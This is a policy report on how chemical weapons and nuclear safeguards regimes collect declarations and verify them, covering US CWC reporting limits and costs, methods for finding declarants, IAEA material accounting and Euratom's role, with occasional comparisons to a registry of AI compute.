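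The best-known prosecution under the Implementation Act did not involve declarations. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a woman who had put toxic chemicals on a rival's car, mailbox and door. The Court held that Congress had not clearly intended the Act's ban on chemical weapons to cover such a local crime, and its decision left the reporting rules unchanged.

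### The limits Congress placed on inspections and reporting

Three provisions of the Implementation Act limit what the OPCW can do or learn in the United States. Section 307 lets the President refuse an inspection of any American facility if the inspection may threaten national security. Section 304 forbids sending samples from American inspections to laboratories abroad. Section 402 exempts mixtures from reporting and routine inspection if they contain less than 10% of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80% of a Schedule 3 chemical.

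Critics of the president's power to refuse inspections point out that the CWC requires states to admit inspectors and has no general exception for national security. The treaty also forbids reservations to its articles, and the power looks like a reservation made through national law. If other governments copied it, those with something to hide would have the most use for it. Defenders reply that a president must be able to protect military secrets and that the power is a last resort.

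The critics seem to have the stronger argument. The treaty lets a state shield sensitive equipment and papers during an inspection, so secrecy alone rarely requires keeping inspectors out altogether. The Act also cannot change US obligations to other members, so a president who used section 307 to block an inspection that the treaty requires would comply with US law but break the treaty.

The argument for the ban on exporting samples is stronger. A sample can reveal how a company makes its product, and American courts and officials would have little control over a sample held abroad. The Senate had already insisted on the ban when it consented to ratification in April 1997. The ban also allows testing at the site, and the supporting statement mentions an inspection of a Schedule 2 facility that included sampling and analysis.

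The ban would matter more if the result of an on-site test were disputed. The treaty lets the OPCW send samples to outside laboratories it has approved. Under the Act, any such laboratory would have to be in the United States, the country whose compliance was in question. Other governments might not trust its findings, even if the work was sound.

The exemption for mixtures gets less attention than the other two provisions, but it can affect the figures every year. The OPCW's cut-off for Schedule 3 chemicals is 30%, while the American cut-off is 80%. Suppose an American company exports 100 tonnes of a 60% mixture. The importing state would declare 60 tonnes, and the American exporter would declare nothing. The OPCW would see a transfer discrepancy of 60 tonnes, although both companies had obeyed their own country's law.

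The American cut-off is also higher for the toxic chemicals in part A of Schedule 2, at 10% compared with the OPCW's usual 1%. Higher cut-offs spare companies the work of tracing minor ingredients. But that does not explain the Schedule 3 rule very well, because a chemical that makes up 79% of a mixture is not a minor ingredient.

### What the system costs

BIS estimated in 2025 that the system takes companies a total of 15,815 hours a year, across 725 filings, inspections and requests for information. Fewer than 725 companies are involved, because some file several times.

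| Item | Number | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 declarations and reports | 2 | 21 |
| Schedule 1 advance notices of trade | 4 | 2 |
| Schedule 2 declarations and reports | 64 | 762 |
| Schedule 3 declarations and reports | 86 | 215 |
| OCPF declarations | 363 | 1,924 |
| OCPF "No Changes" forms | 129 | 658 |
| OCPF "Change in Inspection Status" forms | 6 | 31 |
| BIS compliance requests (estimated) | 50 | 85 |
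| Inspections | 21 | 12,117 |
| Total | 725 | 15,815 |

Inspections account for about three quarters of the hours, though there were only 21 of them. A full OCPF declaration takes far less time, an estimated 5.3 hours. The "No Changes" form takes only 12 minutes less than that, because the company still has to gather the same information to know that nothing has changed.

The numbers of filings and inspections are actual counts, but the hours are rough estimates. BIS based the estimates for the forms on a trial with nine companies before the system began. Only two of the companies tested the Schedule 3 forms, and four tested the OCPF form.

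The estimate for inspections is harder to accept. BIS allows 577 hours per inspection, which would cost about $32,600 at its hourly rate, but companies reported an average cost of $11,928. The supporting statement attributes the 577 hours to mock inspections in one place and to companies' own reports in another. If the companies' cost figure is right, the true burden could be well under 15,815 hours.

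BIS put the government's own costs at $943,572 a year, of which $519,351 went on hosting inspections, including the FBI's part in them. Three full-time employees process all the declarations and reports. BIS asked for public comments on the paperwork in March 2025 and received none.

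## How do national authorities find the companies that owe declarations?

OPCW inspectors choose routine visits from the sites that states have declared, so they will not normally visit a plant that its government doesn't know about. The national authority has to find such plants. The OPCW's *General Obligations Under the Chemical Weapons Convention and Related Tasks* (2002), a checklist for states without chemical weapons, places this work before the treaty takes effect for a state. In practice the work continues afterward, because companies open, change products and cross declaration thresholds every year. A government building a compute registry would have the same problem finding data centers.

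Many companies do not know that the rules apply to them. Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, mentions cosmetics, fertilisers, soil fumigants and pharmaceuticals among the products involved. Some schedule entries also describe a whole family of chemicals without naming its members. One Schedule 2 entry covers chemicals with only one carbon-phosphorus bond if the carbon belongs to a plain methyl, ethyl or propyl group, regardless of the rest of the molecule.

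Lists of chemical names help, but they are not enough to identify every declarable chemical. The OPCW's 2024 handbook on chemicals has 2,236 entries, according to *Handbook on Chemicals* by India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention. But it contains only chemicals that states had declared by the end of 2023, so a chemical can be missing from it and still be declarable. Trade names also make chemicals harder to identify. One revision of the handbook added more than 500 synonyms, according to the Government of Madhya Pradesh's *Reference Guidelines on Chemicals*.

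A company can owe a declaration for a chemical it never sells. The OPCW explains that production includes stable by-products and intermediates that a plant makes and uses up within one process, even if it never separates them. The company may not have measured these chemicals and may have to calculate the quantity. Destroying a Schedule 2 chemical in a waste treatment system counts as consumption. A factory that sells only polymers, which are exempt, may still owe a declaration if it makes the starting material on site.

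The OPCW's 2022 guidance has flowcharts for working out whether an activity is declarable, including a new one for identifying unlisted organic chemicals. These help someone who is already assessing a particular plant, but the treaty leaves each government responsible for making sure that plants are assessed.

*Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000) compares the laws governments used to collect this information. Most had chosen the simplest option and authorised an agency to collect it by whatever means the agency thought appropriate. Some, such as Romania, had written detailed duties into statute, and a few had set up permit systems. Some countries may have changed their laws since 2000.

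### Making companies come forward

Under self-identification, the law describes who must declare and leaves companies to work out whether it applies to them. Canada uses this approach. As of June 2026, the Government of Canada's *Declarations Regulations (Chemical Weapons Convention)* (2010) require any person who carries out a declarable Schedule 2 activity at a plant site to send the national authority a signed declaration by 28 February. In 2000, Canada's maximum penalty for failing to provide information was a fine of $500,000 or five years in prison.

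Tanzman and Kellman argue that too few companies will comply without a penalty, and that a penalty works only if the government spends money to enforce it. A penalty for negligence also gives companies a reason to check whether their chemicals are on the schedules. In 2000 Germany could fine a company that had failed to report through negligence, and Switzerland also punished negligence, though less severely than a deliberate failure. American penalties apply only to wilful violations, so they give a company that is unaware of its obligation little reason to check.

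The United States instead lets a company that is unsure about a chemical ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in writing for a "chemical determination", according to the bureau's *General Information Regarding Declaration, Reporting, and Advance Notification Requirements*. The company gives the chemical's name and its registry number, if it has one, and adds the structural formula if the US rules do not list the chemical by name. BIS must reply within 10 working days. If BIS needs more information, it returns the request and explains what is missing.

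A determination settles which schedule a chemical belongs to, if any. The company still has to work out whether it has passed a threshold, though it can ask BIS other questions by phone or in writing. The service also depends on the company suspecting that it may owe a declaration.

Permit requirements make companies identify themselves to the authority earlier, before they start the work. In Japan, as of 2000, a manufacturer of certain chemicals had to get a permit, keep a diary of its work with them, and give its records to the trade ministry by set dates. Australia also required facilities with permits to report at regular intervals. The Australian Act still provided for permits in June 2014, along with notifications for certain facilities (Federal Register of Legislation, 2014).

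Tanzman and Kellman concede that permits can be complex and even onerous, but think they help identify who must report. This is likely partly because a company has to contact the government before it starts work, when it is also dealing with planning and safety officials who might mention the rule. However, a company that does not realise its chemical is covered will not apply for a permit.

South Africa used registration, which covered more people. As of 2000, anyone who controlled an activity involving controlled goods, or who had such goods in their possession or custody, had to register with the country's council for the non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction. As written, the rule included traders and warehouses that never made anything.

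### Asking companies directly

A government can also write to companies and require an answer. In New Zealand, as of 2000, the Secretary of Foreign Affairs and Trade could send any person a notice requiring information for the declarations. Denmark's trade and industry agency sent questionnaires to the companies affected. A letter is harder to overlook than a regulation, and it reaches companies that would never have checked for themselves whether they owed a declaration.

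Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero contacts about 350 organisations a year, down from about 400 in the 2017 report by BEIS, the business and energy department that then ran the national authority.

The published figures suggest that the authority already knows most of these organisations. The 2025 categories add up to 329, with some organisations counted more than once, and the largest category had 253. So between 253 and 329 organisations declared something, and probably between 20 and 100 of those contacted had nothing to declare. The canvass is therefore good for keeping track of known users and checking some possible ones, but it cannot reach a company that is missing from the mailing list, which the authority has to build by other means.

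BIS has a similar power but uses it more selectively. It periodically sends requests for information to people and facilities covered by the US rules, who have 30 working days to reply. The requests can cover any production, processing, consumption, import or export of the relevant chemicals, but they cannot require a company to create new records. BIS sends about 50 requests a year. If all of them went to existing declarants, they would test the accuracy of the declarations but would not reveal any new companies.

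Industry associations can notify companies that the authority does not know about. In August 2025 India's national authority wrote to chemical facilities about their forecasts for the next year, in *Annual Declaration on Anticipated Activities (ADAA) for the year 2026*. CHEMEXCIL, an export promotion council for basic chemicals, cosmetics and dyes, forwarded the notice to all its members on 2 September. Its *Notice from the National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention (NACWC)* (2025) told members to file online by 30 September and warned that failing to do so was a crime.

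Using an export council to find companies costs the government almost nothing. It suits India, where many small businesses have to file. The National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention's *Declarations* page includes sites below the thresholds and traders that manufacture nothing among those that must file. But an export council reaches only its own members, and a company that makes a chemical for its own use has little reason to join one.

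### Searching existing records

As of 2000, Sweden obtained the information on Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals through its existing controls on products that endanger health or the environment, after slightly widening their scope. A regulator already dealt with the companies already covered by these controls, so the government did not have to find them again.

An authority needs legal access to other agencies' records before it can use them to find companies. Finnish law gave the national authority a right to obtain the information it needed from other authorities. Existing registers may also leave out too much. BIS found this with American environmental reports, though the reports could still provide a list of manufacturers to contact.

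Customs records help national authorities find some of these companies because they cover traders. The Harmonized System, the international classification of traded goods, gives products six-digit codes. The OPCW's *Scheduled Chemicals Database 2022* (2022) includes these codes so that national authorities and customs officers can match shipments to the schedules. An authority can search import records for a code and ask the importers who bought the chemical from them, which could lead it to a factory that has never imported anything.

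The OPCW also publishes a list of the most traded scheduled chemicals and runs courses for customs trainers, according to its website. The OPCW (2025) reported that the role of customs was a main topic at a recent annual meeting of national authorities, which had 200 participants from 128 member states. Malaysia's National Authority for Chemical Weapon Convention lists a customs order on prohibited imports among the laws it uses to carry out the treaty.

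The main difficulty is that one customs code can cover many chemicals, most of them harmless. A country can deal with this by adding its own, more detailed codes. *Chemicals Classified Under HS Codes Controlled by PCD(HS)* (2023), a list from Singapore's National Environment Agency (NEA), gives individual chemicals a product code in addition to the customs code. The same method would separate a scheduled chemical from others with the same customs code, although the list is not specific to the CWC.

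The codes can also lag behind a treaty. The World Customs Organization (WCO) acknowledges that new commitments may take effect before the next edition of the Harmonized System. In 1995, 2011 and 2019, the WCO recommended interim national codes for the Montreal Protocol, which controls gases that damage the ozone layer. The CWC's schedules have changed less often. Member states made the first additions in 2019, when they added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1.

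Finally, an authority can search company websites and trade directories. This should turn up a supplier that advertises a scheduled chemical under a recognisable name, but it will not reveal a factory that makes such a chemical and uses it up internally.

### What each method misses

The comparison below follows from how the methods work, not from measured detection rates.

| Method | Small traders | Mixtures | Companies above a threshold for one year | Universities |
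|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-identification | often unaware of the rules | missed if the buyer does not know the contents | found only if the company tracks its quantities | individual laboratories may be unaware |
| Written demands | found if on the mailing list | found if the letter asks about them | found if already on the list | easy to contact |
| Permits and registration | depends on whether the law covers trade or possession | missed if the user does not know the contents | found if the duty starts below the threshold | found if research use needs a permit |
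| Environmental or product registers | missed if only manufacturers register | depends on the register | found if the register covers smaller quantities | often outside the register |
| Customs records | found if they import or export | often under a different code | found only if the chemical crosses a border | purchases from domestic suppliers missed |
| Industry associations | members only | members may still not know the contents | members only | mostly missed |
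| Websites and directories | found if they advertise | missed if sold under a brand name | mostly missed | mostly missed |

Mixtures are a problem for nearly every method. A factory that buys a branded flame retardant may not know what is in it, let alone whether the concentration is above the treaty's cut-off. Customs officers may classify a mixture differently from the pure chemical. The WCO created a separate heading for mixtures containing gases covered by the Montreal Protocol, so a search for the pure gases alone would miss these mixtures.

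An authority can more easily find companies that exceed a threshold only once if it already collects figures from companies below it. Suppose a plant normally makes 10 tonnes a year of a Schedule 3 chemical, but makes 35 tonnes in 2026 to fill a large order. In Britain it already reports its 10 tonnes for the aggregate data, so the authority knows whom to ask. In the United States it reports nothing in a normal year, so BIS would have to rely on the company noticing that it had passed 30 tonnes. BIS would also have little time to catch the omission, because the three-year rule for Schedule 2 sites does not apply to Schedule 3. If the plant returned to 10 tonnes in 2027, it would owe no site declaration for that year.

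A government can easily list its universities, but their administrators may not know which chemicals each laboratory holds. The treaty also lets laboratories make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes without declaring them. Britain still requires a licence in most cases. In 2025 it issued licences for such purposes to 11 organisations, two of which could produce the chemicals, while only one British organisation declared Schedule 1 activity to the OPCW. The British government therefore knows of several users that do not appear individually in its declarations.

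A wide search also brings in companies that owe no declaration. For example, companies often count sulphuric acid as an organic chemical containing sulphur, although it contains no carbon. According to the OPCW, misreadings of the rules caused a large proportion of its unnecessary inspections at OCPFs. An authority that contacts more companies therefore needs enough chemists to check their answers.

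### Sites that governments found late

The OPCW confirms that governments sometimes identify and declare Schedule 2 and 3 sites only after the sites have operated for several years. In many of these cases the government sends only the latest annual declaration, and sometimes nobody notices that the earlier declarations are missing until inspectors first visit. The OPCW's guidance does not name the countries or companies, or explain how the governments found the sites.

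When a state discovers a site that it should have declared in earlier years, the OPCW asks it to correct every past annual declaration that should have included the site, as far as the available records allow. The state must also correct its national totals. This may be impossible for older years. American companies, for example, have to keep their records for only five years, so if BIS found a site after ten years, the company might be able to document only half of them.

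National statistics hint at larger omissions. The number of facilities that India declared rose from 415 for 2007 to 582 for 2009, mostly because OCPFs went from 360 to 509. Growth was much slower after that, and the total was 680 for 2023. India's national authority gives no reason for the early jump. New factories may explain part of it, but a 40% increase in two years looks more like the authority finding plants that already existed.

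Britain's aggregate data shows a similar jump. The number of contributors fell from 285 in 2006 to 193 in 2010, then rose to 289 in 2012. Between 2010 and 2012, the number of British organisations declaring unlisted organic chemicals fell from 106 to 100, so a general boom in the chemical industry is an unlikely cause. The annual report does not give a reason. The authority may have changed whom it asked, or lost track of some organisations and found them again. If it did lose track of them, some of the British totals sent to the OPCW around 2010 were probably too low.

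## How do nuclear operators' records reach the IAEA?

Nuclear operators keep a running account of the material that arrives, leaves and remains on site, whereas chemical declarations mostly give yearly totals for a site or a country. The operator measures and records the material, a state authority checks the entries, and the state sends reports to the IAEA, in some cases every month. In the European Union, Euratom does much of the state's work, and a joint agency does the same for Argentina and Brazil.

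The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), a template usually called INFCIRC/153, gives the basic rules. Each state and the IAEA also agree on "subsidiary arrangements", which set out the procedures for the country and each plant.

### How a plant keeps its accounts

The IAEA needs to understand a plant's design before it can track the nuclear material inside. Under the IAEA's 2016 guidance, a state reports a new facility as soon as it decides to build or authorise it. The state sends a preliminary design at least 180 days before construction begins, and the final design at least 180 days before nuclear material arrives. Madden (2026) explains in *Viewpoint*, from experience as an IAEA safeguards evaluator, that designers who plan for safeguards early can avoid expensive changes later.

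The IAEA uses the plant's design to decide on its material balance areas, each of which has its own accounts. The operator must be able to measure everything that crosses an area's boundary and establish how much is inside. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), most facilities have only one area, but large factories and reprocessing plants often need several. A state can also combine several small users in one area. The state must report to the IAEA when an operator moves a drum of uranium out of an area, but not when the drum only moves to another shelf inside it.

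Within each area, the operator measures material at agreed points, such as the inputs, outputs and stores. It keeps its accounts by batch, a quantity handled as one unit and described by a single set of measurements, such as one fuel assembly or several drums of the same powder. The operator records plutonium and enriched uranium in grams, and natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium in kilograms. For enriched uranium, it gives both the total weight and the weight of the isotopes that can sustain a chain reaction.

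The operator must also keep the evidence behind these figures, including weights, laboratory results and calibration data, for at least five years. Its measurements must meet the latest international standards or be equally good.

The operator sends its reports to the state authority. The handbook advises countries with a large nuclear industry to split the authority into a section that processes the data and one that inspects plants. It also recommends keeping the authority independent of operators and of bodies that promote nuclear energy. Some authorities do their own full accounting of the material, while others do much less. Australia has simplified the paperwork by giving permit holders a copy of the IAEA's own form, which DFAT issued as *Inventory Change Report (ICR)* (2011).

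Full accounting starts when uranium or thorium is pure enough to make into fuel or enrich, so it does not cover ore in a mine. After that point, no threshold keeps small users out, unlike in chemical site declarations. A state may ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts, but the country's total exempted material may not normally exceed limits such as 1 kilogram of plutonium or 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

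States with little or no nuclear material can use a broader exception, the small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the detailed procedures. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 99 states had such a protocol in operation on 30 June 2025. Thirteen of them still used an old version that suspends even the first report on their material and the IAEA's right to verify it. The IAEA no longer draws any safeguards conclusion about those 13 states.

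### What the state sends, and when

A state's first report lists all its nuclear material subject to safeguards and is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the safeguards agreement takes effect. After that, the state sends three kinds of regular report for each material balance area.

| Report | Contents | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory change report | each batch added or removed, with the date and, where relevant, the origin and destination | 30 days after the end of the month in which the change happened or the operator established it |
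| Physical inventory listing | every batch present at the stocktaking | 30 days after the stocktaking |
| Material balance report | opening inventory, increases, decreases, closing inventory and any difference | 30 days after the stocktaking |

The physical inventory listing accompanies the material balance report and supports its closing figure. The subsidiary arrangements set the dates for stocktaking, which usually takes place about once a year.

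Some inventory changes happen without any material crossing the boundary. For example, a running reactor uses up uranium and produces plutonium, and the state must report both. The state also reports accidental losses and material that the operator has discarded as waste.

If a fuel factory receives uranium on 3 June, the state has until 30 July to report it. By contrast, the OPCW may wait almost 15 months for the final figures on a Schedule 2 chemical that a plant makes in early January.

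When material moves between two areas, both operators record it. The receiver enters the sender's figure, then reports any difference from its own measurement. For example, if the sender recorded 50.0 kilograms and the receiver measures 49.9, the receiver enters 50.0 and reports a "shipper/receiver difference" of 0.1 kilograms. The OPCW has no similar check on sales inside a country.

States must also give advance notice of larger exports, normally at least two weeks before the operator prepares the material for shipping. The threshold is one "effective kilogram", a unit that counts material more heavily the closer it is to weapons use. For uranium enriched to at least 1%, the state multiplies the weight by the square of the enrichment. One effective kilogram therefore equals 625 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4%, or 25 kilograms enriched to 20%. For plutonium, it equals 1 kilogram.

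Twice a year, the IAEA sends the state a statement of how much material each area should contain according to the reports, which lets the state look for mistakes. The state is responsible for correcting them, and the IAEA keeps a record of every change.

Besides its regular reports, the state must send a special report without delay if an unusual incident suggests a loss of nuclear material above an agreed limit. It must do the same if an unexpected change to a container or building has made it possible for someone to remove material.

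### Balancing the books

At each stocktaking, the operator compares the amount that should be in the area with the amount that is there. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for":

**opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory = material unaccounted for**

Receipts here include every kind of increase, and shipments include every kind of decrease. Suppose a fuel factory begins the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 150. It should have 1,050 kilograms left, but its staff measure 1,048:

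**1,000 + 200 − 150 − 1,048 = 2 kilograms**

The 2-kilogram difference may have arisen because the measurements were slightly off, powder stuck in the pipes, or the operator underestimated its waste. According to the IAEA handbook, such a difference is not in itself a sign that material was diverted, but it gives an estimate of how much might have been available for diversion.

A factory that handles nuclear material as powder or liquid will usually find some difference between its records and what it measures, and it may find more material than it recorded. A reactor operator can count sealed fuel assemblies, so the expected difference is zero. An inspector could count AI chips in the same way, but the count would not show what the chips had been used for.

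To judge the 2 kilograms, the IAEA has to know how accurate the measurements were. Suppose each of the four figures has an independent standard error of 0.1%. The standard error of the result, in kilograms, is then:

**√(1.000² + 0.200² + 0.150² + 1.048²) ≈ 1.5**

Measurement error alone would produce a difference of at least 2 kilograms, in either direction, about one time in six. If the standard error of each figure were only 0.02%, the standard error of the result would be about 0.3 kilograms, and the factory would need another explanation. INFCIRC/153 therefore requires the IAEA to give the limits of accuracy whenever it states an amount of material unaccounted for.

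The seriousness of a shortfall also depends on the type of material. Two kilograms of natural uranium contain only about 14 grams of uranium-235, while two kilograms of plutonium are a quarter of the 8 kilograms that the IAEA has used as the amount needed for an explosive device. If a plutonium plant had a two-kilogram shortfall at four stocktakings in a row, the total would reach that amount.

A difference of zero does not prove that nothing is missing. An employee who stole 2 kilograms from the fuel factory could record shipments of 152 kilograms instead of 150. The books would then show 1,048 kilograms, which is what the staff would find at the stocktaking. The customer might still expose the theft by measuring the delivery and reporting only 150 kilograms. But a government that organised the theft could falsify both the factory's and the customer's records.

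### What inspectors measure for themselves

The IAEA therefore also checks the accounts itself. Under INFCIRC/153, inspectors can take their own measurements, watch the operator take samples, obtain duplicates of those samples, check the calibration of instruments, and arrange to use the agency's own equipment. With the state's agreement, they can also install cameras and apply seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

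Because the reports list individual batches, an inspector can pick a drum from the physical inventory listing, find it and check its contents. OPCW inspectors can also examine a chemical plant's records, but the declaration they check gives only the site's totals for the year.

The IAEA normally gives at least a week's notice of a routine inspection. For plants and sealed stores with plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, the minimum is 24 hours. The agency can also make some routine inspections without warning.

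According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states in 2025. It collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals. This is a far larger operation than the OPCW's, although the two bodies may not count visits in the same way.

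The accounts are of limited use if inspectors cannot reach the material. In 2025 the IAEA could not draw any conclusion about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The agency had figures for that material but could not confirm that they were still accurate.

### Does a better national system mean fewer inspections?

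INFCIRC/153 limits routine inspections and lets the IAEA decide how much inspection to do within the limit. The limit for a reactor is 50 inspector-days a year. For a plant with plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, it depends on how much material the plant holds or handles in a year. A plant with 400 effective kilograms could receive up to 600 inspector-days.

The quality of the state's accounting system is one of five factors the IAEA uses to decide how many inspections to carry out. The agency considers whether the system is independent of the operators, how promptly the state reports, and whether the state's figures agree with the agency's own measurements. It also considers how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is. This gives governments a reason to report promptly and accurately.

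The type of nuclear industry a state has probably affects how many inspections it receives more than the quality of its records does. When the IAEA plans its work in a state, it estimates how long that state would need to obtain material for a weapon by each possible route. It calls a route of up to two years "near term" and one of five years or more "long term". It gives more attention to short routes and to those that involve more sensitive material. A state with an enrichment plant would probably receive more inspections than a state with one small research reactor, even if the state with the plant kept much better records.

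According to the IAEA, the detection goals for each route depend on the state's nuclear technology, its safeguards agreement and the kind of conclusion the agency has already drawn about the state. The IAEA does not list good accounting among these factors, but it can affect how much work the agency must do to meet the goals. If a state has capable inspectors of its own, for example, the IAEA may be able to check a random sample of their findings instead of repeating their work.

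By June 2025 the IAEA had applied the latest version of this planning method to 45 states. The expected number of visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of them and rose slightly in a few.

### Companies that have no nuclear material

Even perfect accounts of declared material cannot reveal a plant the state has hidden. Iraq had a safeguards agreement while it ran a secret nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA says it had to look for undeclared material and activities as well because of the discovery of that programme and later events in North Korea. Some of the measures for doing so needed new legal authority, which the Additional Protocol provides.

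States with an Additional Protocol must also declare activities that support a nuclear programme, even if they do not involve nuclear material:

- Manufacturers of certain nuclear equipment, such as rotor tubes for enrichment centrifuges, appear in the declaration with their location and the scale of their operations.
- The state describes research on the nuclear fuel cycle that it funds, specifically authorises or controls, including work that it sponsors abroad.
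- Nuclear sites need a map and a description of every building, whoever owns it.
- For uranium mines and the plants that concentrate uranium or thorium ore, the state gives the location, operating status and estimated capacity.
- Exports of listed equipment go into a quarterly report that says where the buyer intends to use the equipment.
- The state also submits its approved plans for developing the fuel cycle over the next ten years.

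Most of this information is due within 180 days of the protocol taking effect, with updates by 15 May each year. Export reports are due within 60 days of the end of each quarter.

An engineering company that has never handled uranium can therefore become a declarant. Such a company may have had no previous contact with the nuclear regulator, which makes the national authority's job harder. The IAEA points out that a state may also have to involve several ministries. For example, an education ministry may oversee university research, while a natural resources ministry may regulate the mines. The safeguards authority needs a legal right to obtain information from all of them.

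The rules for private research are weaker. If the government has no part in a project, the state only has to make "every reasonable effort" to declare it, and only if the work concerns enrichment, reprocessing or certain kinds of radioactive waste. The state would not have to declare a company's design work on a new type of reactor if the company used its own money, had no specific government authorisation and used no nuclear material.

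Equipment declarations are useful because the IAEA can compare them with other information. Suppose a company declares that it makes 1,000 centrifuge rotor tubes a year. The state reports exports of 600, and the country's only enrichment plant needs 300. The IAEA would have reason to ask what happened to the other 100. A compute registry could use figures from chip manufacturers in much the same way.

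The IAEA is not allowed to check Additional Protocol declarations mechanically or systematically. It can visit selected places on nuclear sites, and selected mines, to check that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. It can visit an equipment manufacturer only to resolve a question or an inconsistency in the declarations. If the state cannot provide access to the manufacturer, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA in another way.

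On 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements in force also had an Additional Protocol. Together, a comprehensive agreement and the protocol let the IAEA reach its "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 2024, the IAEA reached this conclusion for 75 states. The European Union gives the same number for 2025, with the IAEA still evaluating 63 others. Joining the protocol therefore does not guarantee the broader conclusion, and the evaluation can take years.

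### How the United States divides the work

Safeguards on American civil facilities are voluntary. In 1967, President Johnson offered to open these facilities to the IAEA, partly to show other industrial countries that safeguards would not put their companies at a disadvantage. The resulting agreement took effect in 1980 and covers civil facilities except those with direct significance for national security. The government gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities, and the agency chooses which of them to safeguard.

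In practice the IAEA has inspected very few of them. It has little reason to spend much of its budget checking whether a country with a large nuclear arsenal has diverted civil material to make another weapon. The American system is therefore a good example of how to collect the data, but it provides little evidence on whether the two-layer design can catch a cheating government.

| Who reports | Responsible agency | Rules |
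|---|---|---|
| Companies and other organisations with a nuclear licence | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | 10 CFR part 75 for IAEA safeguards |
| The Energy Department's own sites | Energy Department | the department's internal orders |
| Companies with declarable activities outside the NRC's authority | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | 15 CFR parts 781 to 786 |

Under the NRC's *§ 75.33 Accounting reports*, licensees file reports for each IAEA material balance area. A "Nuclear Material Transaction Report" serves as the inventory change report, and a "material status report" gives the balance after stocktaking. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also required licensees to record batches in the same units as the IAEA's template.

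Some American deadlines are much shorter than the international ones. A licensee must report a receipt of material within 10 days, according to the copy of the rules on FindLaw. If it receives uranium on 1 June, it must report by 11 June, while INFCIRC/153 gives the state until 30 July, so the government has seven weeks to check the figures.

The deadlines for physical inventories left the government much less time to check reports. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a licensee's material status report was normally due within 30 days of the start of the inventory. INFCIRC/153 gives the state 30 days after the inventory has been taken to report to the IAEA. If the inventory took one day, a licensee that used its full 30 days would have left the government almost no time to review the report.

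The accounting data goes into the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System (NMMSS), a national database that the Energy Department and the NRC share. Licensees report to it under domestic rules even if the IAEA has not selected their facility. The United States can therefore prepare many of its IAEA reports from data it already collects, whereas BIS had no equivalent source for chemicals.

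The US Additional Protocol took effect in January 2009. Under the Commerce Department's rules, BIS collects declarations from companies outside the NRC's authority that make nuclear equipment, carry out certain research or run uranium mines. Annual reports are due by 31 January, three and a half months before the IAEA's deadline. BIS also arranges access for IAEA inspectors at these locations, much as it does for the OPCW at chemical plants. The United States can withhold information and refuse access for activities of direct national security significance.

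Two companies in the same supply chain may report to different agencies. For example, a company that makes zirconium tubes for reactor fuel but has no nuclear material declares its tube production to BIS, while the company that fills the tubes with uranium reports the uranium through NMMSS under NRC rules. If the IAEA has selected the fuel factory, it receives both companies' figures and can check whether the number of tubes is plausible for the amount of fuel.

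## What changes when a regional body stands between operators and the IAEA?

A government has less control over a regional body than over its own national authority, because people from other countries also check the accounts and visit the plants. The two such bodies are Euratom, which covers the European Union, and the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which covers Argentina and Brazil. Britain left Euratom in 2020 and now runs a national system, and comparing the two arrangements gives a rough idea of what the regional layer added.

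### Euratom

The Euratom Treaty of 1957 makes the European Commission responsible for ensuring that civil nuclear material in the EU is not diverted from its intended use. The Commission has two powers over companies that the IAEA lacks. Its rules bind nuclear operators directly, so companies must report even if their member state has not passed a law requiring it. It can also penalise operators, with measures ranging from a warning to taking away their nuclear material.

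The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) took effect on 6 July 2025 and replaced Regulation 302/2005. Operators keep using most of the old reporting forms until 16 October 2028. The European Commission (2025) explained that the old regulation had worked but had gradually become less effective as technology changed. The new regulation extends electronic reporting and reduces the requirements for organisations that hold small amounts of material.

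An operator must send the Commission a full technical description of a new plant at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives. For larger plants, the Commission then consults the operator and the state, and issues a decision that sets the plant's material balance areas, measurement points and frequency of stocktaking.

Operators normally have 15 days after the end of the month to send the Commission their inventory change reports, which leaves it about two weeks to check them before the IAEA's deadline. Operators normally have three weeks to answer the Commission's questions, so some questions may still be open when the Commission reports to the IAEA.

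National governments keep a few tasks. For each nuclear site, the government names a representative who sends the Commission the yearly site description that the Additional Protocol requires. A national authority can also report for a group of small users if together they hold no more than one effective kilogram.

The agreement between Euratom and the IAEA, INFCIRC/193, took effect in February 1977 and now covers the 26 EU states without nuclear weapons. France has a separate agreement, and the Commission's regulation does not apply to French defence sites or material. According to the text on Likumi.lv, Latvia's legislation website, the states that already belonged to Euratom when they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty insisted on a "verification agreement" between themselves, Euratom and the IAEA. They already had inspectors and wanted the IAEA to verify their inspection system instead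 of replacing it.

Under a protocol to INFCIRC/193, the Commission collects operators' reports, passes the required information to the IAEA and carries out its own inspections. IAEA inspectors attend some of these inspections and can do part of their work by observing the Commission's inspectors. Where observation is not enough, the IAEA inspectors can make their own checks.

### ABACC

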